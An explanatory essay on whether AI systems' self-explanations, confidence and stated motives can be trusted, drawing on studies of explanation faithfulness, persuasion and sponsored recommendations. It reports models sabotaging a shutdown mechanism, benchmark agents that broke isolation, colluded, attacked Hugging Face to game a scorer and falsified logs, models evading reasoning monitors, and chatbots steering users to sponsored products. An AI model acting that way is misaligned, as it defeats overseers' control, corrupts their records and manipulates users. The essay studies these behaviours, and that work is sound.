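NSG = (A with explanation − A without explanation) / (1 − A without explanation).

If explanations raise the number of correct predictions from 70 to 80 out of 100, they correct 10 of the 30 mistakes, so the NSG is 0.33. An NSG of 0 means explanations don't help, and a negative one means they mislead.

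Mayne and colleagues applied this test to 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, using 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and from a set of moral dilemmas. The two cases in a pair usually differed in one or two features. Every model's explanations helped, with an NSG between 11% and 36.5%. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar test with both human readers and language models in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, and Mayne and colleagues describe that study's findings as positive.

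Mayne and colleagues tested whether an explanation helps simply because it spells out how any sensible person would think about heart disease. They replaced each model's explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

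The models' own explanations have a small but real advantage over the outsiders'. The outsiders' explanations produced 88% to 95% as much gain, although the outsiders knew nothing about how the first model had reached its answer. Most of the benefit therefore came from information that another model could guess. People guess in a similar way when they expect a system to decide as they would, and both kinds of guess should fail when the system's reasons are unusual, such as a shop's instruction to favour old stock.

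Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five of their observer models to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on which model gave the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers on each side it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Both choices spared the women, though the principle it had stated did not mention sex.

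In most of the data, however, misleading explanations weren't associated with sensitive features. When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were more often misleading if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues therefore think the models mainly had difficulty describing how they weighed complicated factors. They also point out that the models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. A shop's AI assistant might have one, so we can't tell from these results how faithful its explanations would be.

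### What models report about their own ability

A model's explanation can accurately describe its reasons for an answer even when its stated confidence is too high or too low. The simplest way to check that confidence is to collect all the answers the model gave with, say, 80% confidence and calculate what percentage were correct. For a well-calibrated model, it would be about 80%.

The evidence on how well language models judge themselves is mixed. Young cites early work by Kadavath and colleagues showing that models can predict to a significant extent whether they will answer a question correctly. But Palod and colleagues cite a study by Xiong and colleagues that found models were often overconfident, particularly on tasks that required specialised knowledge. Mayne and colleagues, citing work from 2024, say the general view is that models' calibration is inconsistent. The cited studies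 all date from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

Overconfidence matters most near the point where a person's decision would change. The student should let the assistant order her laptop only if its chance of success exceeds two thirds. If she believes its stated confidence of 80%, she expects to save 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 hours. But if it succeeds only 60% of the time when it states that confidence, she will lose 2 hours on average.

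She could correct for this if the error were consistent. Suppose laptops that the assistant recommends with 95% confidence are suitable 75% of the time, and those it recommends with 80% confidence are suitable 60% of the time. She should then accept only the first group. But she needs a track record to learn how far to discount the assistant's stated confidence.

In their initial experiments, Mayne and colleagues also found that explanations tended to be more useful for predicting a model's behaviour when the model expressed more confidence. Low confidence may therefore be a reason to doubt the explanation as well as the answer. But this pattern holds only on average, and some confident explanations will still mislead.

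### Self-preservation or confusion about instructions

Checking what a model writes about its aims is harder than checking how often it is right. A 2025 dispute shows how the same reasoning trace can support two accounts of a model's motive. Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, gave models maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. Many readers took this as a sign that the models wanted to survive.

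Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment with the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro and read its traces. When the model didn't comply, it wrote that it needed to find a way to finish its main task, or at least keep the progress it had made. A model with a drive to survive might write this because the task gave it a reason to stay on. Confusion could produce the same words, because the user had asked the model both to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, without making clear which mattered more. In a third of the runs in which the model didn't comply, its traces suggested another kind of confusion, raising the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

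Changing the instructions can help distinguish the two accounts. If the model was confused, a clear order of priority should remove its resistance. If it wanted to survive, the resistance should continue, and should grow as the threat becomes more serious. The researchers ran each version 1,000 times and counted the model as complying only if it immediately took the action that would shut it down.

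| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| Told in advance that a shutdown might come and that it must comply | 84% |
| Told that allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Told the same, and that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after it has finished the problems | 100% |

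The last two rows are the most informative because a model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted being wiped, and should have resisted shutdown even after finishing its work. The model never resisted in 1,000 runs of each version, so the true rate of resistance in each is probably below about 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the same clarified instructions, with 500 runs for each version.

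However, the result depends on exact wording. Palisade's attempts to clarify the instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it, and the DeepMind researchers confirmed that those instructions worked less well than theirs. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, also found that behaviour varied with the strength and clarity of the instruction. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, the part of the input where developers normally put their standing instructions.

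The experiment also can't rule out a weak preference for survival that clear instructions override. Even if the model avoids shutdown only to finish its task, that is still some cause for concern, because almost any task is easier to finish if nobody turns the model off. But the remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the problem is an unclear order of priority, a developer may be able to fix it by adding a sentence to the instructions. If the model valued survival for its own sake, the fix would probably have to come from training.

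The traces suggested what to test, but they alone couldn't show whether the model was trying to finish the task or to stay on, because both goals required the same actions until the researchers separated them.

### What a group of AI agents was trying to find out

Investigators of a much larger incident in July 2026 had far more text to read, but they could not run such an experiment on the model mainly responsible. OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its programs can't be exploited in the intended way, which means many agents faced an impossible task. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange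 messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, although the attack might look like an attempt to steal the answers.

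The investigators based their inference partly on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. Other stated reasons were to get solutions to particular tasks or access to shared resources.

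The agents' situation and earlier behaviour supported the same conclusion. Within hours of starting to communicate, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, so a stolen answer key would have been of little use to them. But they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't obtained its flag in the intended way. The attack grew out of days spent looking for ways around this check. As part of that effort, some agents had given up their own chance of passing to gather information about the scorer for the others.

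The belief was false. OpenAI hadn't set up the check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. An investigator who knew only what the agents did and how OpenAI scored the tasks would have had trouble explaining why they went to so much effort. The mistaken belief, which appeared in the traces, explained it.

The content of the traces also makes them more credible. The agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, which they would hardly have done to make a good impression. They tried to alter the record of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, although a scorer with access to their full transcripts could have read that too. One agent wondered whether anyone logged its thoughts. If a writer thinks nobody will read an admission, it can be credible for much the same reason as an admission against the writer's interest.

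The inference could still be wrong, because a trace can leave out an important influence, as the hint test shows. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents' training was such an influence here. They had learned to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, and may therefore have treated requests from them as instructions. If so, this tendency might explain why many of them joined, whatever reasons they wrote down. The investigators found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", but did not investigate where this inclination came from.

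The records weren't completely reliable either. In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified the log of their actions. Every case the investigators noticed was a small, obvious test, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to notice. The transcripts were also missing just under a tenth of the agents' message board activity.

The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice. One agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysing agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and in one case failed to make clear that its behaviour was malicious and deceptive. Wijk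 and colleagues didn't see any of the analysing agents lie, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

OpenAI chose the period that the investigation covered and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators took no payment and stand by their conclusions, but they acknowledge that wanting companies to keep inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They couldn't question the main model or run it again, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They could not, for example, test whether new copies of it lost interest in the scorer when told that nobody would check their transcripts.

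Despite these weaknesses, the claim that the group as a whole wanted to understand the scorer is fairly secure, because reasoning, messages and behaviour all support it, and a few small forgeries would not change that. The motives of any particular agent are less certain. Greenblatt's statement that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans is also weaker, because it depends on an automated search for such cases, and the AI analysts tended to read the agents' behaviour charitably.

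### Training that keeps reasoning honest

Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been careless about their reasoning because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Suppose the grader lowers the score whenever the model writes in its reasoning trace that it is going to cheat. The model can then raise its score by not cheating, or by cheating without writing about it. If the second is easier to learn, training will teach the model to hide its cheating. Baker and colleagues warn of this danger in the title of their 2025 paper, *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation*.

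If the grader sees only the final answer or the result of the task, the model has no direct incentive to write reasoning traces that please the grader. But the grader also can't reward good reasoning or correct bad reasoning. The traces may still be incomplete, since a model may omit an influence because mentioning it never affected its score.

Even a trace that is incomplete or not fully faithful can be useful for monitoring, which means reading it to detect misbehaviour. It only has to reveal whether the model is planning to misbehave. In September 2026, however, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that the company's new class of models could evade such monitoring under adversarial conditions. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the overview acknowledges a substantial decrease in monitorability compared with GPT-5.6.

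Another approach is to train models to give a truthful account of themselves. *Training LLMs for honesty via confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model answers and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. The reward for the report depends only on its honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't lower the score for the answer. This avoids the problem with grading the trace, because leaving out a fault doesn't increase the model's reward. Mayne and colleagues cite this work among several studies showing that further training can make models report internal information more accurately.

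The value of a confession depends on how often the model confesses when it has done something wrong. Suppose an assistant breaks its instructions in 10 of 100 tasks and confesses by mistake in 2 of the other 90. The user wants to know how confident she can be, when it doesn't confess, that it followed her instructions.

| Violations confessed | Chance of a violation, given a confession | Chance of a violation, given no confession |
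|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 80% | 2.2% |
| 3 of 10 | 60% | 7.4% |

In the second case, she learns little from the lack of a confession, because she already knew that the chance of a violation was 10%. Researchers can measure these rates only in cases where they know independently whether the model broke its instructions. Such cases are easiest to construct for obvious violations, so a model could do well on them and still fail to report subtler violations.

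The same difficulty affects any attempt to reward honest explanations, because a grader that can't tell whether an explanation is faithful may reward one that is merely plausible. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses the model's behaviour as the check, training the model to write reasoning from which an observer can predict its answers to related questions. An assistant that claimed to choose laptops by weight but chose them by profit margin would do badly in this training if some of the questions included a light laptop with a low margin.

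## Explanations designed to win trust, and how to guard against them

A shop that profits from its customers' trust has little reason to train its assistant to be candid. It may prefer to test several explanations and keep the one that sells the most laptops, and that explanation need not contain anything false.

### Leaving out what people would object to

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested how much trust a developer can gain by choosing which reasons to mention. Their example was software that predicts which defendants will flee or commit another crime, to help American judges decide whom to release on bail. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such software should use. The students most wanted it to consider previous jail terms and failures to appear in court, and most wanted it to ignore race and gender.

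The researchers then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the facts the students wanted it to use. They generated three explanations, each a set of if-then rules that reproduced nearly all of the model's predictions. Forty-one of the students saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Predictions reproduced | Would trust the model |
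|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender and both wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with both wanted facts, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. It appeared even though the researchers had warned everyone that the rules described correlations, not causes.

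The rules could leave out race and still match the model because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that this can happen even when an explanation reproduces every prediction. They imagine two features that always have the same value, one acceptable and one forbidden. If the model uses the forbidden feature and the explanation names the acceptable one, their predictions always match. The same was true of the laptop assistant that ranked by profit margin. As long as the most suitable laptops also had the highest margins, "It picks the laptop that suits you best" would have correctly predicted every recommendation.

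An observer could therefore use such an explanation to predict ordinary decisions without ever noticing the omission. The omission would show only in cases where one of the correlated facts differs and the others don't, such as two defendants who differ only in race.

Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting people question the system. The other six students used a tool that could show, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to establish much, and they already knew which question to ask. A customer who asks the laptop assistant about profit margins still has to rely on the shop for the answer.

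### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

Other explanations defend false answers. In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) measured how much more persuasive a false verdict becomes when an explanation accompanies it. Each of 1,192 Americans rated 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system called the statement true or false, and participants could revise their answer. About half the participants saw only the verdict, and the rest also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model. Around half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

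Wrong verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. This is the finding in the paper's title, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers had not registered the comparison in advance. Also, someone whose first rating is roughly right has little room to move when an honest explanation confirms it. A person who rates a true headline at 4 can go up by only 1 point but down by 3. Deceptive explanations could therefore produce larger changes without being better arguments.

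Whether an explanation was logically valid made some difference to belief. Danry and colleagues call an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict is true. One explanation supported a headline about the news channel Newsmax planning to expand on the grounds that the channel backed Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both could be true of a channel with no plans to expand, so the explanation is invalid. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid. (One sentence in the paper calls this an increase, but the coefficient is negative.) For true headlines, validity made no significant difference.

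Checking the logic doesn't help against a valid argument with a false premise, because the reader needs to know the facts. Even the researchers seem to have got a fact wrong. They list "The black box in a plane is black" as true and classify an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This was a trivia item, so it doesn't affect the results for headlines.

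People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues also asked about the system's ability, benevolence and integrity, but analysed trust as a single score, so we can't tell whether doubting the system's motive would have helped.

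In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) consider an attacker who leaves a system's answer alone and changes only how the explanation presents it. In their experiment, 205 people each saw 40 exam questions with an AI system's answer and explanation, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Ten answers were right and came with valid explanations. The other 30 were wrong and came with explanations meant to make them convincing. The experiment shows how well people could tell the right answers from the wrong ones, but it can't show how much the presentation added to their trust, because the answers differed as well as the explanations.

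Participants said they based about 65% of their ratings mainly on the explanation. In those cases, they rated wrong and right answers almost the same, with averages of 4.53 and 4.59. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Results also varied by topic.

| Topic | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
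| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

On easy questions, people trusted wrong answers 1.29 points less than right ones. On hard questions, they trusted wrong answers 0.20 points more.

Younger and less educated participants were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Trust was only 0.14 points lower for wrong answers among people aged 18 to 24, compared with about 0.6 points among those aged 45 to 64. The difference was 0.19 points for people with some college education or less, and 0.56 for those with a bachelor's degree. These two findings may partly overlap, since the researchers recruited some participants at a university, where many people are young and don't yet have a degree.

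Fan and colleagues also count people with high initial trust in AI among the most vulnerable, because they trusted wrong answers more than other groups did (4.61). But they trusted right answers even more (5.78), and the gap between the two ratings was larger than in any other initial-trust group. In Lee and See's terms, their trust was too high but had good resolution.

### When a sign of trustworthiness is warranted

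Liao and Sundar developed a model called MATCH of how people judge an AI system from the cues it displays. They call a cue warranted if it meets three conditions:

- Truthfulness: the system's creator uses it without intending to deceive.
- Relevance: it reflects the system's ability, the benevolence of the intention behind it or the integrity of its process.
- Calibration: it leads the intended users to trust that quality about as much as they should.

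The laptop assistant could display several cues that differ on these conditions.

| Cue | Truthfulness | Relevance | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This laptop weighs 1.2 kilograms" | Fails if the shop uses it to distract from a ranking by margin | Some, to ability | Poor if bad assistants can give the same fact |
| "I know how tiring a heavy bag is" | Fails, since the software has never carried one | None | Poor, because it suggests sympathy |
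| "30% of each score comes from our margin" | Met if the figure is right and the shop isn't hiding something worse | High, to motive | Good if the buyer understands how much 30% can change the ranking |
| An outside audit of the ranking | Met if the shop reports the findings fairly | High, to motive | Good if the buyer knows what the auditor checked |

Truthfulness is the hardest condition to check, because the student can confirm the laptop's weight but not why the shop chose to mention it.

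A cue may also be warranted for one user and not for another. Liao and Sundar imagine an app, HealthChecker, that suggests diagnoses to patients and shares them with their doctors. An explanation based on symptoms should help the doctor judge the app, since she can assess the reasoning. A patient may just take it as a sign that the app is clever, and would do better to look at doctors' ratings of its earlier diagnoses.

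In this example, Liao and Sundar assume that the app's creators are truthful, and they expect patients to judge well from a certificate issued by the company's internal review board. That expectation is reasonable if the creators are truthful, but a company that wanted to mislead patients could set up a board to approve whatever it did.

### Whether an expensive sign is an honest one

Liao and Sundar recommend expensive cues such as positive audit trails, thorough documentation and certificates from established review boards. They draw on costly signalling theory, which holds that a signal stays reliable if those who lack the quality it advertises can't afford to send it. They acknowledge that these cues could push out smaller businesses, and that policymakers need a more detailed account of how expense relates to a company's resources and gains.

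A rich developer with bad motives is a difficult case for this recommendation. Suppose an audit costs $50,000 and lets a shop display a badge. The badge would bring in $30,000 for a small honest shop, $400,000 for a large honest one and $600,000 for a large one whose assistant steers buyers towards high-margin products. If every shop that pays gets the badge, both large shops will buy it and the small one won't. The student would learn that a shop with a badge is large, but not whether it is honest.

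An expensive signal is better evidence of an AI system's ability than of its motives. If a rich developer buys better product data for its shopping assistant, the assistant becomes more able. Buying a badge meant to show good motives doesn't make the motives any better, and the developer may even pay for it partly with profits from steering buyers.

What makes an audit informative about motive is that a dishonest shop is more likely to fail it. Suppose the auditor detects steering with probability p, always passes honest shops and publishes every failure, which costs a shop $300,000 in lost sales. The dishonest shop's expected gain from an audit, in thousands of dollars, is

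600(1 − p) − 300p − 50 = 550 − 900p.

The dishonest shop will therefore avoid the audit only if p is above about 0.61. If the fee were $20,000, the small honest shop could afford the badge, and the dishonest shop's threshold would rise only to 0.64. But if shops could keep failures secret, the dishonest shop would pay the original fee unless p exceeded 0.92. A cheap audit that is thorough and public is thus better evidence than an expensive one that is lax or confidential, and small firms can more easily afford it.

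### What each safeguard can reveal

Sources and two-sided arguments help readers check whether an answer is right, so they are mainly useful for judging an assistant's ability. An assistant that serves the shop's interests can cite an accurate battery test and admit that the fan is loud, yet never mention a cheaper laptop that would suit the student just as well. Fan and colleagues propose that systems verify every figure and citation in an explanation and label any they cannot verify. They did not test this, and the shop could still mislead customers with verified facts.

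Motive requires evidence from outside the explanation.

| Safeguard | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and two-sided arguments | Whether the evidence supports this answer | Better options that the system left out |
| Disclosed interests | Who gains from which answer | Whether the gain influenced the answer |
| Audit of instructions and ranking rules | What the company told the system to aim at | Tendencies that the system learned in training |
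| Tests in which interests conflict | Whose interests the system favours in practice | Conflicts that nobody tested, and who intended the result |

Disclosure is the easiest of the last three for users to get, but companies provide it unevenly. According to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), as of May 2026 OpenAI stated that ads may appear below ChatGPT's answers for eligible users of its Free and Go plans. Meta's official pages disclosed no paid placement within Meta AI's answers. When a company discloses nothing, users can't tell whether it has nothing to disclose or has chosen to withhold something.

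### A trial of disclosure

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested disclosure in a setting close to the laptop shop. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five language models. Software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time.

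The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
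| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

With the warning and labels, participants chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often, a difference that was not statistically significant. Judging by the standard errors, the real effect could be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The researchers also ran the condition with labels two weeks after the one without them, so differences between the two groups of participants may have affected the result.

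Salvi and colleagues suspect that people noticed the labels but didn't use them to judge the chatbot's advice. That seems plausible, because the labels didn't show how the chatbot treated the unsponsored books. It often attached warnings to those books or described them only briefly, and this treatment predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored books did.

However, choosing a sponsored book was not necessarily a mistake. The software had picked the sponsored books at random, so they were as good as the others on average, and none cost more than $10. A reader could correctly infer that the chatbot was promoting a book and still want to read it. A study in which the chatbot promotes a laptop that costs $200 more than the student needs to spend would better test whether disclosure protects people.

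Participants later chose between keeping their book and taking $1. They could change their choice after the researchers explained the experiment and revealed which books were sponsored. The share keeping the book then fell by about 5 percentage points in all three groups with a persuasive chatbot. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels, which suggests that the labels had left out something that mattered to them.

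Disclosure can still affect what people believe about an AI's motives. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites an experiment by Qin and colleagues in which disclosing an advertisement reduced trust in the AI by making it seem less neutral. People may therefore become more suspicious of an assistant and still buy what it recommends. Salvi and colleagues recommend independent audits and separating product recommendations from promotion, but they tested neither.

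### Testing a system when interests conflict

Researchers can set up a conflict between the user's interests and the company's and record which side the system takes. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 language models recommend flights on behalf of a company that earned commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged but did not require the models to favour those airlines. Each model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers picked the sponsored airlines at random in each trial, so a preference for particular brands could not explain the results.

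Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. All the models received the same encouragement, so the outcome depended on the model as well as the company that deployed it. A company that wants high commissions could choose a more compliant model.

Whether a model disclosed its sponsor was a poor guide to whether it favoured the traveller or the sponsor. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the models that most often put the traveller first, but in a test of disclosure it failed to reveal the sponsorship 98% of the time.

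Averaged across models, the rate of sponsored recommendations was 64.1% for well-off travellers and 48.6% for disadvantaged ones. An auditor who posed only as a student on a budget would therefore tend to underestimate how often an assistant favours the company.

An auditor with access to the shop's system could run a more exact test by sending the same request many times and changing only the shop's profit margins on two laptops. Suppose the assistant recommends laptop A in 70 of 100 trials when A earns the shop more, and in 30 of 100 when B does. Nothing that matters to the student has changed, so a lack of good product data can't explain the difference. The test would also expose a learned bias that isn't in the shop's instructions, as long as the assistant doesn't recognise the auditor's requests and treat them differently.

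However, the result might not hold for other ways of asking. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test on twelve models and tried adding short user requests. The most effective request, about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) long, reduced sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models.

The student could protect herself in a similar way by asking for a table of every laptop under $1,000 with its price, weight and battery life. She could then see whether the assistant had passed over a cheaper laptop. But if the shop had told the assistant to leave some laptops out, she would have to compare the table with the shop's full catalogue to find out.
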